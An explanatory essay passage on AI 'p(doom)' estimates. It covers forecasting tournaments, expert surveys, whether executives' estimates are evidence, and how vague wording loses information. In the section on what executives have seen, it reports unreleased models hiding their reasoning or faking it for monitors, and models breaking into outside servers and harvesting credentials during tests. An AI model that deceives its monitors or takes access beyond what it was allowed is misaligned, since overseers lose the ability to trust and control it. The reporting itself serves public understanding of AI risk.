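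### Forecasters who tried to persuade each other

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. About half of the 169 participants were experts in fields such as AI, nuclear weapons and disease. The rest were "superforecasters", people with a proven record of predicting events up to about two years ahead. The participants deliberated in four stages between June and October, according to Hadshar, who described the results with the institute.

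Forecasts in the Forecasting Research Institute's existential risk tournament ran to 2100, too far off to wait for the results. The institute therefore offered bonuses to people who wrote persuasive arguments and accurately predicted other participants' forecasts, according to its *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022), co-written by two of the tournament's designers, had already warned that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to this subject because feedback is slow and good stand-ins for long-run outcomes are hard to find.

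In one forecasting exercise, the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, and another quarter said 0.25% or less. Three-quarters of the superforecasters said 1% or less. Narayanan and Kapoor, who consider the exercise the best of its kind, point out that an estimate near the top of the AI experts' range is at least 100 times one near the bottom of the superforecasters' range.

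Neither side changed its views much after four months of argument. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) say this is easier to explain if participants were looking for support for what they already believed, with little risk of soon being proved wrong, than if they were carefully updating on evidence. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

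The format may also be partly to blame. In comments under the announcement, one participant recalled waiting more than a week for replies and forgetting the subject by the time they came. Another commenter noted that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts were not a neutral sample either. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and that movement has long treated AI as a threat to humanity's survival.

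In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with a smaller group of 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 who were not. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* gives the two groups' estimates of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 as 20% and 0.12%. The groups searched for questions whose answers might narrow the gap. According to the institute's full report, the best one they found would close only about 5% of it, or roughly one percentage point. Over a thousand years, however, the worried group put the chance of very bad outcomes from AI at 40% and the sceptics put it at 30%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon things might go wrong, which a p(doom) without a date doesn't show.

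### What the early results showed

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, a later review written when the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known, reports that superforecasters and experts had both underestimated AI. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Those forecasts earn Brier scores of about 0.95 and 0.84, close to the worst possible score of 1. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

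Superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7% across the Olympiad and three other tests of AI ability, while experts had given them 24.6%. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, October 2026) compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that the error had continued. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most, while AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred.

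This undermines the advice in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay that anyone who gives weight to the tournament's estimates should prefer the superforecasters' to the AI experts'. They based that advice on past research, which had found that trained forecasters do better than specialists. The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, and the superforecasters were less accurate on the AI questions. The experts could still be wrong about extinction, because someone who correctly predicts that AI will soon win medals in mathematics can be mistaken about whether it will kill anyone.

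In the review, participants' accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk, so it gives little help in identifying the best judges of catastrophe. Participants did much better than members of the public, but individually they couldn't beat a simple rule that assumed nothing would change, or another that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably. However, a median only cancels errors in different directions, so if most people in a field share an assumption about AI, their median will reflect it.

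### How much depends on the wording

The most widely quoted expert figure comes from a 2023 survey of thousands of AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) asked them several questions about outcomes as bad as human extinction. Depending on the question, between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance, DailyAI reported. A journalist could therefore accurately write that "over half" or "little more than a third" of researchers see at least a 10% risk.

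Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that half of a survey's respondents put the chance of human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" at 5% or more, and it criticizes the question's framing. The answers are also hard to use as estimates of extinction, because the question includes futures in which people survive but permanently lose control.

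Changing the answer format can shift estimates far more. The Forecasting Research Institute also surveyed 912 college graduates, who gave a median probability of 5% for human extinction from any cause by 2100. When it asked people from the same sample for odds, such as "1 in 1,000", and showed them examples of unlikely events, their estimates were about a million times lower. Replying to a comment on the institute's announcement, an employee said the effect was probably smaller for experts, who had usually thought about the subject beforehand, and for superforecasters, who are used to working with probabilities, but nobody had tested this.

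A shift that large suggests that most members of the public have no stable small probability in mind. According to the institute's *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, people usually treat a very unlikely event as impossible, but give it too much weight when asked to think about it. Executives may be less susceptible to this than the public, but interviewers nearly always ask them for a percentage too.

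### Estimates from 2026

The 2022 and 2023 figures predate most of what AI can now do, and several groups have since collected new ones. In May and June 2026, the institute asked its standing panel of AI experts how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's population dies within a five-year period. The median estimates were 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100.

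The panel also gave separate estimates for slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a median estimate for 2100 of 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress. A single estimate that doesn't assume a rate of progress combines both possibilities.

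Another survey produced higher estimates using a lower threshold for catastrophe. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Valiaveedu and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which a panel answers in rounds and sees a summary of the group's views in between. The experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years, according to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The study counted an outcome as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, according to *Prioritizing risks from AI*, a post about the study. By comparison, ten percent of the world's population is over 800 million people. The 10% and 0.3% estimates therefore don't contradict each other.

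AI systems now forecast AI catastrophe themselves. On 11 September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook, for which four leading models research the question separately and give their own probabilities. The institute updates the forecasts weekly, according to its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026). At launch, the models' median probability of an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of people was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100, according to the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). For 2050, the individual models' estimates ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%.

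| Who gave the estimate | When | Event | Deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts in the tournament | 2022 | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament | 2022 | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
| Worried group | 2023 | AI causes an existential catastrophe | 2100 | 20% |
| Sceptical group | 2023 | AI causes an existential catastrophe | 2100 | 0.12% |
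| Expert panel | 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people | 2100 | 5% |
| Expert panel, assuming slow progress | 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people | 2100 | 2% |
| Expert panel, assuming rapid progress | 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people | 2100 | 10% |
| Four AI models | 2026 | AI kills at least 10% of people | 2100 | 12.3% |

*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions, but that researchers still need to learn how far this success carries over to other kinds of question. The models also search the web before answering, so their estimates may partly repeat the human ones. However, they can answer thousands of questions about unlikely events, a task that would bore people, so a proper test of skill at small probabilities is much more practical with models.

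Even specialists can misstate what these estimates refer to. The institute's announcement of the new forecasts attributes to Amodei an estimate of a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades, but he gave no timeframe and was not referring specifically to extinction.

### Replies to the critics

Defenders of forecasting point out that we can check forecasters by scoring their predictions of events smaller and nearer than a catastrophe. The expert panel, for example, gave a 62% chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. It also gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens by 2050, will happen by 2031, which implies about a 15% chance by 2031. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, is sceptical of exchanging estimates of doom, but he agrees that smaller losses are observable and might tell us something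 about larger risks.

Some shorter-term forecasts have already proved wrong. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, experts on biological threats predicted that AI would not reach a certain ability until after 2030, but it already had. Errors like this matter for p(doom) because the expert panel's estimate for 2100 is five times as high with rapid progress as with slow progress. Someone whose low estimate depends on AI advancing slowly should raise it if AI advances quickly.

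This reply succeeds as a defence of forecasting AI progress, which Narayanan and Kapoor also support, but it is a much weaker defence of the headline estimates of catastrophe. Worried and unworried forecasters were about equally accurate on the tournament's first 38 questions, although 38 questions are too few to rule out a modest link between worry and accuracy. The next large batch of answers is due in 2030. To find more informative questions, the Forecasting Research Institute tested a method called conditional trees between May 2022 and October 2023. The method looks for near-term events that would change people's estimates of AI risk. Until such events have tested the rival views, a good record of forecasting AI progress is a reason to listen to someone's argument about catastrophe, but not to adopt their probability estimate.

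A second reply is that if nobody can justify an estimate of 10%, nobody can justify 0.01% either. This objection can be made against Narayanan and Kapoor, who also say in their essay that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. A reader commented that they could hardly be confident of that if the risk was so hard to estimate. Their partial answer is in a footnote, where they say that the burden of justifying numbers falls on the people calling for restrictions on freedom. That is a reasonable view about who has to make the case for a law, but it isn't evidence that the risk is small.

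This second reply succeeds. Unless Altman has knowledge that these forecasters lack, the doubts about Amodei's 25% apply equally to his own "very low".

It is harder to say what a government should do in the meantime. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of estimates and would do some good even if the risk were negligible. The same reader asked why policies shouldn't also have to do good if the risk is high. Their test is biased because it would rule out fire insurance, which is a waste of money for anyone whose house never burns down. People can also favour precautions without agreeing on a probability. In a survey reported by Sandle (2026) in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, more than half of the AI researchers wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI.

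Another commenter raised the problem that an estimate that already takes people's precautions into account can't be used to judge whether those precautions are needed, and better forecasting would not solve this. If everybody were sure that a mission would deflect an asteroid heading for the Earth, the probability of disaster would be close to zero, but cancelling the mission for that reason would be a terrible mistake. Astronomers can work out the risk from an asteroid if nobody acts, but it is unclear what "nobody acts" would mean for AI, because companies make their systems more controllable as part of making them useful. Forecasters can still compare particular policies, and the white paper that launched the AI-run forecasts includes some early attempts. Such a comparison could be useful even if both figures were too high, as long as the difference between them was roughly right.

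## Does an executive's estimate tell the public anything an outsider's does not?

Executives have no better method for estimating the odds of catastrophe than the forecasters in these tournaments and surveys, but they see AI models that the public has not seen, and they decide how fast to build the next ones. The public could therefore learn something from their estimates about the danger, or about the intentions of people who affect it.

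An executive who gives an estimate of catastrophe and keeps building AI may show the public how much risk he is willing to impose on others, even if his estimate is no more accurate than an outsider's. Suppose a bus driver says that the bridge ahead has a one-in-four chance of collapsing, and then drives onto it. The driver is not an engineer, so the passengers may have learned nothing about the bridge, but they have learned that he will drive them across it despite believing the risk is that high.

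### How far an estimate should move a listener

Bayes' rule covers testimony as well as other evidence. The listener multiplies their old odds by a likelihood ratio, which here is:

P(executive gives an alarming estimate | danger is real) ÷ P(executive gives an alarming estimate | danger is not real)

The danger is "real" here if AI will end in catastrophe on the path companies are now taking. A listener who gives that a 1% chance has odds of 1 to 99. If the executive is equally likely to give an alarming estimate whether or not the danger is real, the listener stays at 1%. If an alarming estimate is three times as likely when the danger is real as when it isn't, the odds become 3 to 99, a probability of 2.9%. If it is ten times as likely, the odds become 10 to 99, a probability of 9.2%.

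Calling the estimate worthless as evidence means claiming that the likelihood ratio is exactly 1, which is a much stronger claim than saying that executives are bad at estimating. A smoke alarm that usually goes off because of burnt toast is still some evidence of fire. But the calculation is no reason to adopt the executive's own number. Even with a ratio of 10, a listener who started at 1% and heard an executive say 25% would end up at about 9%.

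If an executive's alarming estimate would be evidence of danger, a reassuring one is evidence against it. Suppose an honest executive has a 50% chance of giving an alarming estimate if the danger is real and a 5% chance if it is not. An alarming estimate is then 10 times as likely if the danger is real. A reassuring one is only about 0.53 times as likely (50% versus 95%), so a listener who put the danger at 1% would lower that to 0.53%.

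How a motive to mislead changes these figures depends on its direction. The table adds a 50% chance that, whatever the truth, the executive would sound alarmed, perhaps because fear helps sales, or calm, perhaps to reassure customers and regulators.

| Executive | After an alarming estimate, a listener at 1% moves to | After a reassuring one, to |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 9.2% | 0.53% |
| 50% chance of sounding alarmed regardless | 1.4% | 0.53% |
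| 50% chance of sounding calm regardless | 9.2% | 0.77% |

A warning loses most of its value as evidence if the executive may have a motive to frighten people, because it goes from being 10 times as likely when the danger is real as when it isn't to only about 1.4 times as likely (0.75/0.525). A possible motive to reassure makes warnings rarer but no less convincing, since it halves the chance of hearing one whether or not the danger is real. How much the public can learn from Amodei's 25% or Altman's "very low" therefore depends heavily on whether each of them is under pressure to frighten or to reassure.

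### What executives have seen

The best reason to think the ratio exceeds 1 is that executives have information outsiders lack. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said both companies had unreleased models that were far more powerful than their public ones and difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some of the most advanced models hid their reasoning, or wrote out false reasoning to satisfy the people monitoring them.

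An early look at such models helps a forecaster a lot. Suppose an outsider thinks slow and rapid progress are equally likely. Averaging the expert panel's estimates of 2% for slow progress and 10% for rapid progress gives 6%. An executive who has seen the next generation of models work may be able to rule out slow progress, which would raise the estimate to 10%.

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control. Someone who has tested the unreleased successors to those systems is better placed than an outsider to know whether that still holds.

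An executive's advantage over outsiders shrinks as companies disclose what they have learned. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its models, including one still in internal testing, had hacked into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face. Days later Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three other organisations during tests, according to ABC7's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026).

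By October, when Anthropic published its IPO prospectus, the count was four models. One had used a password it found to gain administrator access, then collected more credentials and looked at someone's personal information. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, adds that the company found no evidence of the models pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks or trying to evade oversight. An outsider can learn far more from these details than from a percentage, because someone who hears "25%" can't tell how much of it comes from a recent test that went wrong and how much from an argument the speaker has long believed.

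Chief executives may not be the best-informed people in their companies. Several employees told Mills that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. Insiders also disagree. Some think researchers can solve the control problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

Executives' view of their own models may also be getting worse. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that its models have become better at concealing their objectives, so its ability to measure their alignment (how well their goals match what people intend) "may decline". Anthropic's models also do a growing share of its safety research, so a badly aligned model could corrupt the evidence that executives rely on.

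### Does doom sell?

The most common reason for dismissing executives' warnings is that they are marketing. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, accepts that the risks may be real. But he argues that a warning works as advertising whether or not the speaker intends it to, because customers will assume that a technology capable of ending civilisation can also handle everyday tasks such as email.

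Some financial analysts agree that the warnings help AI companies. *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (Peck, 2026) reports Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence saying that a company promoting a share sale wants this sort of attention. If AI is that dangerous, companies and governments will have to buy more of it to defend themselves. The timing also encouraged suspicion. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* points out that Evan Hubinger's public warning came weeks before a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion.

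At least one company has made a model sound scarier than it was. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, a public account of the model's training and failures, described a test but left out the prompts and interventions of the people running it, according to Quanta Magazine (2026). Readers could therefore easily credit the model with more initiative than it had shown. Other critics, including the linguist Emily Bender, say warnings of catastrophe distract from the harm AI already does to workers and the environment. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) summarises their case.

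The economist Noah Smith (2026) replies in *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen* that no competent salesman would talk like this, and imagines someone going door to door with a microwave oven that might destroy the human race. Investors are also divided. Paul Kedrosky told Peck that some of them fear the warnings will backfire by prompting the White House to take a stake in the companies. Naveen Sarma, an analyst at S&P, said that the end of civilisation doesn't come up in meetings, which suggests that the warnings affect share prices less than people suppose.

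The fullest defence is Alexander's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), which cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company ties. Over half saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power. Some people have also risked a lot of money to give the same warning, including Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares. In October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when he did not work in technology, Amodei was already discussing whether superintelligence would destroy humanity.

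This is strong evidence that companies did not invent the danger to sell products, but weaker evidence about how and when executives choose to talk about it, because an executive who sincerely believes in the danger can still consider the share price.

Alexander's evidence also weakens the case for treating executives as special witnesses. If academics who have never seen an unreleased model are just as worried, access to such models is probably not what worries executives. If Amodei was concerned in 2013, that concern did not come from anything he later saw inside a company. The survey is from 2024, so it can't show whether the models of late 2026 have changed insiders' opinions. An executive who said "my estimate doubled after last month's tests" would give the public much better evidence than one who repeated a long-held figure.

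*Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, objects to the whole discussion because arguing about executives' schemes can't show whether AI research is on course to kill everyone. The objection holds for readers who have the time and knowledge to assess the arguments directly. Most of the public doesn't, and people who have to rely on somebody's word need to know what that person stands to gain.

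### Other reasons to discount an estimate

Jacob Coxon, the researcher whose resignation from Anthropic set off the September debate, thinks executives are mostly under pressure to sound calm. He wrote that many of them "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private, according to The Washington Times (2026). Coxon had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, so he could have heard both versions, although he was also trying to raise the alarm. Hinton's departure from Google in 2023 offers some support for Coxon's view, since he left to speak freely about the risk, according to Fortune (2026).

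Altman's answers are consistent with this too. Smith reports that Altman once told the publisher Mathias Döpfner that the risk of extinction was about 2%, and later called it only "big enough to take seriously". If Coxon is right, such public statements are more likely to understate executives' fears than exaggerate them.

Mills considers the risk factors in Anthropic's prospectus, which fill more than 90 pages, the most extreme in history. Mowshowitz (2026), by contrast, thinks in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company plays down the danger "quite a lot", because it mentions existential risk only briefly and mostly treats alignment as an ordinary engineering problem. Both could be right, since the document is alarming for a prospectus but mild compared with what Hubinger says. Its general warnings are weak evidence of what Anthropic's executives believe. Companies about to sell shares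 have good legal reasons to list every risk they can think of, so Anthropic would probably have mentioned catastrophe even if its executives thought it very unlikely.

Even honest estimates can mislead, because worried people seek out the subject. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at a Harvard event about a book arguing that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment from unimpeded AI development was 50% before anyone spoke and 70% afterwards. Even the first figure was well above the results of similar surveys of experts and the public.

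AI companies select people in a similar way. A company known for its concern about safety will attract worried employees whether or not they are right to worry. People who come to think catastrophe is likely also tend to leave. Kokotajlo, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%, no longer works at an AI company. Executives who stay are therefore unlikely to hold the highest estimates, so the public shouldn't expect to hear 80% from the head of an AI company even if the evidence supported it.

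Some figures may not be based on evidence. Axios explains that inside a lab, a p(doom) of 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. Someone who says "10%" to mean "I don't know" would give that figure regardless of the latest test results.

Technology executives' failed forecasts are a good reason to doubt their dates, but they don't tell us much about whether executives exaggerate danger. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, recalls that Bill Gates predicted in 2004 that spam would disappear within two years, and that Musk said about fifteen years ago that a person would walk on Mars within ten. Both men were too optimistic about how soon technology would arrive, whereas forecasters have recently tended to underestimate AI. Jones was also writing for a campaign group and chose only failures, so the list is weak evidence of how often executives are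 right.

Given so many reasons to discount it, a bare percentage probably has a likelihood ratio much closer to 1 than to 10. But a ratio of exactly 1 is hard to believe, because it would mean that an executive who had watched models break out of their test environments was no more likely to sound alarmed than one who had watched them behave as intended.

### What nobody inside a lab can see

Even perfect knowledge of a company's own models would leave much of the estimate uncertain. In the framework with four layers of safety, people inside a lab may know unusually well whether technical obstacles are holding AI back, what goals it has and whether anyone could detect a dangerous system. They have no such advantage in predicting whether society will stop AI development.

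Amodei's plan for slowing down depends on other companies and on governments around the world. Altman wants companies to start coordinating without waiting for legislation, according to ABC7. Neither can find out from an internal test whether rivals or China will cooperate.

Anthropic's dealings with the US government have been just as hard to foresee. According to Nolan, President Trump said in February 2026 that he had directed federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, after it would not agree to allow all lawful uses of its models. The Department of War then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with the company in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the label in September. A diplomat or a constitutional lawyer may well forecast questions like these better than anyone who builds AI.

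Executives also have to predict each other's behaviour. The risk Amodei sees depends partly on how fast OpenAI moves, which depends partly on how fast OpenAI expects Anthropic to move. Each executive also has some control over the risk he is estimating, so his estimate includes a forecast of his own behaviour.

### What an executive is willing to risk

The clearest difference between an executive's estimate and an outsider's is that the executive can slow an AI company down. Hinton may be just as worried, but he doesn't run one. When the head of a company puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% and keeps building, the public learns that he is willing to continue despite that risk. A regulator can act on this information even if the 25% has no scientific basis.

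In *Dear AI Companies*, the computer scientist Cal Newport argues that executives who warn of catastrophe condemn themselves. In his view, if they believe what they say, the only moral response is to stop at once and do everything possible to stop other companies, and if they don't, they are frightening millions of people for money.

Newport gives too little weight to the possibility that an executive expects the danger to be greater if the company drops out. To use invented figures, one executive might put the risk at 25% if the company carries on and 30% if it stops and leaves the work to less careful rivals. That executive could defend carrying on as a way to reduce the risk. Another who put the risk at 25% if the company carries on and 20% if it stops could not. Both would answer "25%" when a reporter asked for their p(doom), so the reporter should also ask what the risk would be if the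 company stopped.

Insiders do reason like the first executive. According to TechSpot, Coxon says people at Anthropic "believe no one else will act responsibly", so they feel they must build the technology themselves despite the risk. He thinks many at OpenAI have not fully grasped the stakes. Smith also thinks the main motive is fear of rivals, including Musk and the Chinese government. But the belief that no one else will act responsibly is convenient for anyone who wants to keep building, and the companies can't all be more careful than their competitors.

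Smith also considers a more selfish motive. AI might extend human life indefinitely, so someone who would otherwise die within a few decades could be tempted to accept a 25% chance of dying sooner. Parents who want their grandchildren to inherit a world would be foolish to take the same bet. Smith doubts that the hope of a longer life mainly drives the companies, but it shows why an executive's idea of an acceptable risk might differ from the public's.

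Executives' estimates have matched their conduct to some extent. In March 2026, Smith observed that the more worried founders, such as Amodei and Musk, had pushed harder for a pause than Altman had. But a high estimate does not show what an executive plans to do. Mowshowitz concluded from the October prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down on its own and that its central business plan was to use AI to build better AI. A month later, Amodei announced the training delay. Nobody could have worked out either the plan or the delay from his 25% estimate.

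An executive could make an estimate more useful by naming the level of risk at which the company would stop. Altman's refusal to accept a 10% risk comes close to this, but it can't restrain OpenAI unless somebody estimates the risk.

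## Does a vague answer hide more than a hedged number?

People need to know which side of Altman's 10% limit an estimate is on before they can apply it. Amodei's range of 10–25% is on the wrong side. Hassabis and Ibrahim's answer, "not zero", could be on either side, and even Altman's own "very low" is probably, but not certainly, under the limit.

An executive who dislikes exact figures could give a hedged estimate, which is a number or range with a statement of how weak its basis is.

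### How much each answer conveys

Suppose a listener thinks a speaker's credence in catastrophe is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% or 50%. Information theory measures an answer by how far it narrows the possibilities. An answer that narrows n equally likely possibilities to m conveys log₂(n/m) bits, so one bit halves the possibilities.

| Answer | Credences still possible | Information |
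|---|---|---|
| "Non-zero" | All five | log₂(5/5) = 0 bits |
| "Very low", meaning 1% or less | 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% | log₂(5/3) = 0.74 bits |
| "10 to 25%" | 10% | log₂(5/1) = 2.32 bits |

The range conveys so much partly because only one credence on the list falls inside it. If the list also included 15% and 20%, the range and "very low" would each leave three of the seven possibilities and convey 1.22 bits, while "non-zero" would still convey nothing.

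The score for "very low" also holds only if the listener knows the highest probability that the speaker would call very low. If the speaker might call 10% very low too, the phrase rules out only 50% and conveys 0.32 bits. A listener who wrongly assumed a limit of 1% would be worse off still, because they would rule out a credence that the speaker might hold.

These bits measure how much the listener learns about the speaker's belief, not about AI. An executive's estimate would convey just as many bits if he had no good evidence for it.

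### When a rough number is enough

An estimate can be very imprecise and still settle a decision. If a precaution costs C and the disaster would cost L, the precaution is worth taking when:

risk removed > C/L

Suppose a government could spend $1 billion on emergency equipment that would be certain to prevent an AI accident costing $500 billion. The equipment is worth buying if the risk of the accident is above 0.2%. At a risk of 1%, it saves $5 billion on average, and at 20% it saves $100 billion. The government should buy it in either case, so it doesn't need to know which figure is right. But at a risk of 0.01%, the average saving is only $50 million, which is less than the equipment costs. Calling the risk "non-zero" or "very low" doesn't help the government decide, because both descriptions fit 1% as well as 0.01%.

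If the equipment cost $25 billion, the threshold would be 5%. The purchase would then be worth making at 20% but not at 1%, and an answer of "very low" would be enough to reject it. How much a vague answer hides therefore depends on the decision as well as the wording.

Even when the possible loss is human extinction, knowing that the risk is "non-zero" isn't enough to decide whether a precaution is worth its cost. If we value eight billion lives at $1 million each, a $1 billion precaution that removes the whole risk is worth buying only if the risk is above about one in eight million. A one-in-a-billion risk is non-zero, but it would not justify the expense.

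An executive uses his own estimate of the risk of catastrophe when he decides how much to spend on safety, so anyone judging whether he takes enough care by his own standards has to know roughly what that estimate is.

### What people understand by a phrase

Intelligence agencies discovered long ago that their own staff disagreed about what such phrases meant. In March 1951 an official American estimate warned that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who had helped to produce the estimate, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that the head of the State Department's planning staff asked him a few days later what odds the phrase stood for. Kent told him about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was taken aback, because he and his staff had assumed much lower odds.

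Kent then asked the other members of the board that had approved the wording, and their answers ranged from about 20% to about 80%. They had gone over the text together and approved the sentence without agreeing on what it meant. Kent was only questioning a few colleagues informally, but a later survey by David Wark, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, also found much disagreement about such expressions, except for "probable" and some of its equivalents.

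A misunderstanding like this may have contributed to the Bay of Pigs disaster. In 1961 America's military chiefs privately put the chance that Cuban exiles could overthrow Fidel Castro at about 30%. They wrote to President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success", which he took as encouragement, according to *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018). The general who wrote the report said afterwards that he had expected people to understand "fair" as "not too good".

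The United Nations' climate panel tried to solve the problem by publishing a guide that assigns a range of probabilities to each of its phrases for likelihood. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por asked people to put numbers on these phrases in sentences from the panel's reports. Their answers often differed from the official meanings, even when they had the guide in front of them. *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, by Budescu, Por and colleagues, repeated the test with 25 groups in 24 countries, using 17 languages. Members of the public took the phrases to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel had intended.

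If people interpret executives in the same way, Altman's "very low" sounds less reassuring than he means it to, and a phrase for a very high risk would sound less alarming than intended. Budescu (2016) advised the panel to print a range beside each phrase and to narrow it where the evidence allowed, as in "Likely (65%–75%)".

Conversations about p(doom) have the same difficulty. The explainer *What is "p(doom)"?* points out that "I'm optimistic" may mean a probability below 1% to one person and below 20% to another. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist when an interviewer asked for her p(doom). Asked whether that meant zero, she said it was more like 15%. Pichai also says he is optimistic, but nobody can tell from that whether his number is closer to 1% or 15%.

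### What rounding costs

Intelligence officials have defended vague phrases in almost the same words as Hassabis. In 2007 America's National Intelligence Council said that precise numbers "would imply more rigor than we intend". Friedman and colleagues, who cite this explanation, set out to test whether the extra detail in numerical forecasts had any value.

The researchers used 888,328 forecasts made by 1,832 people between 2011 and 2015 in a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. The 380 questions covered events such as elections and nuclear tests. The researchers divided the 0–100% scale into a few wide bins and replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its bin. Three bins, for example, correspond to "low", "moderate" and "high" confidence. They then calculated how much this worsened the Brier scores.

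| Forecasters | Seven bins set by US intelligence | Seven equal bins | Three bins | Two bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, average | 0.7% worse | 1.9% worse | 11.8% worse | 31.4% worse |
| Untrained individuals, average | 0.5% worse | 0.5% worse | 5.9% worse | 15.0% worse |
| Superforecasters, average | 6.1% worse | 40.4% worse | 236.1% worse | 562.0% worse |
| Superforecasters, median | 1.7% worse | 10.2% worse | 54.7% worse | 141.7% worse |

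The superforecasters' losses look enormous because their original scores were good. Someone who gives an event a 4% chance gets a Brier score of 0.0016 if it doesn't happen. With only two bins, the forecast becomes 25% and the score rises to 0.0625, about 39 times as bad.

Hassabis is right that precision is useful only up to a point. Most people lost little accuracy when their forecasts were rounded into seven bins. For a typical question, the loss was detectable only with fewer than about six bins, though the average superforecaster could make use of about eleven. An executive can therefore reasonably give a p(doom) of "about 10%", even though nobody should take the difference between 11% and 12% seriously.

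Altman may have been too modest when he left exact numbers to better statisticians, because skill with numbers and education hardly predicted who could make useful fine distinctions. Practice and an hour of training in probability were better predictors.

The evidence is weaker for the small probabilities that matter most here. When the researchers rounded forecasts below 14% to the middle of that bin, superforecasters' scores got much worse. Among forecasters in general, the average score got slightly worse and the median slightly better, but both improved under a logarithmic scoring rule. Rounding probably protected many people from overconfidence. Friedman told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, which studies the risk of mass killing, that the gains from precision were especially large for very rare events. But in his study this seemed to hold mainly for forecasters with an excellent record,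 and no executive has shown such a record.

The forecasts also looked only 76 days ahead on average, and the forecasters always gave numbers. The researchers imitated vague language by rounding those numbers, so they didn't measure how accurate people would be if they thought in words from the start.

Even so, seven equal bins would be far too few for a debate about catastrophe. In the 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, the median AI expert's estimate of extinction from AI was about eight times the median superforecaster's. Both estimates would have fallen in the same bin, "remote", and readers given only that word would not have known that the two groups disagreed.

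### When silence is bad news

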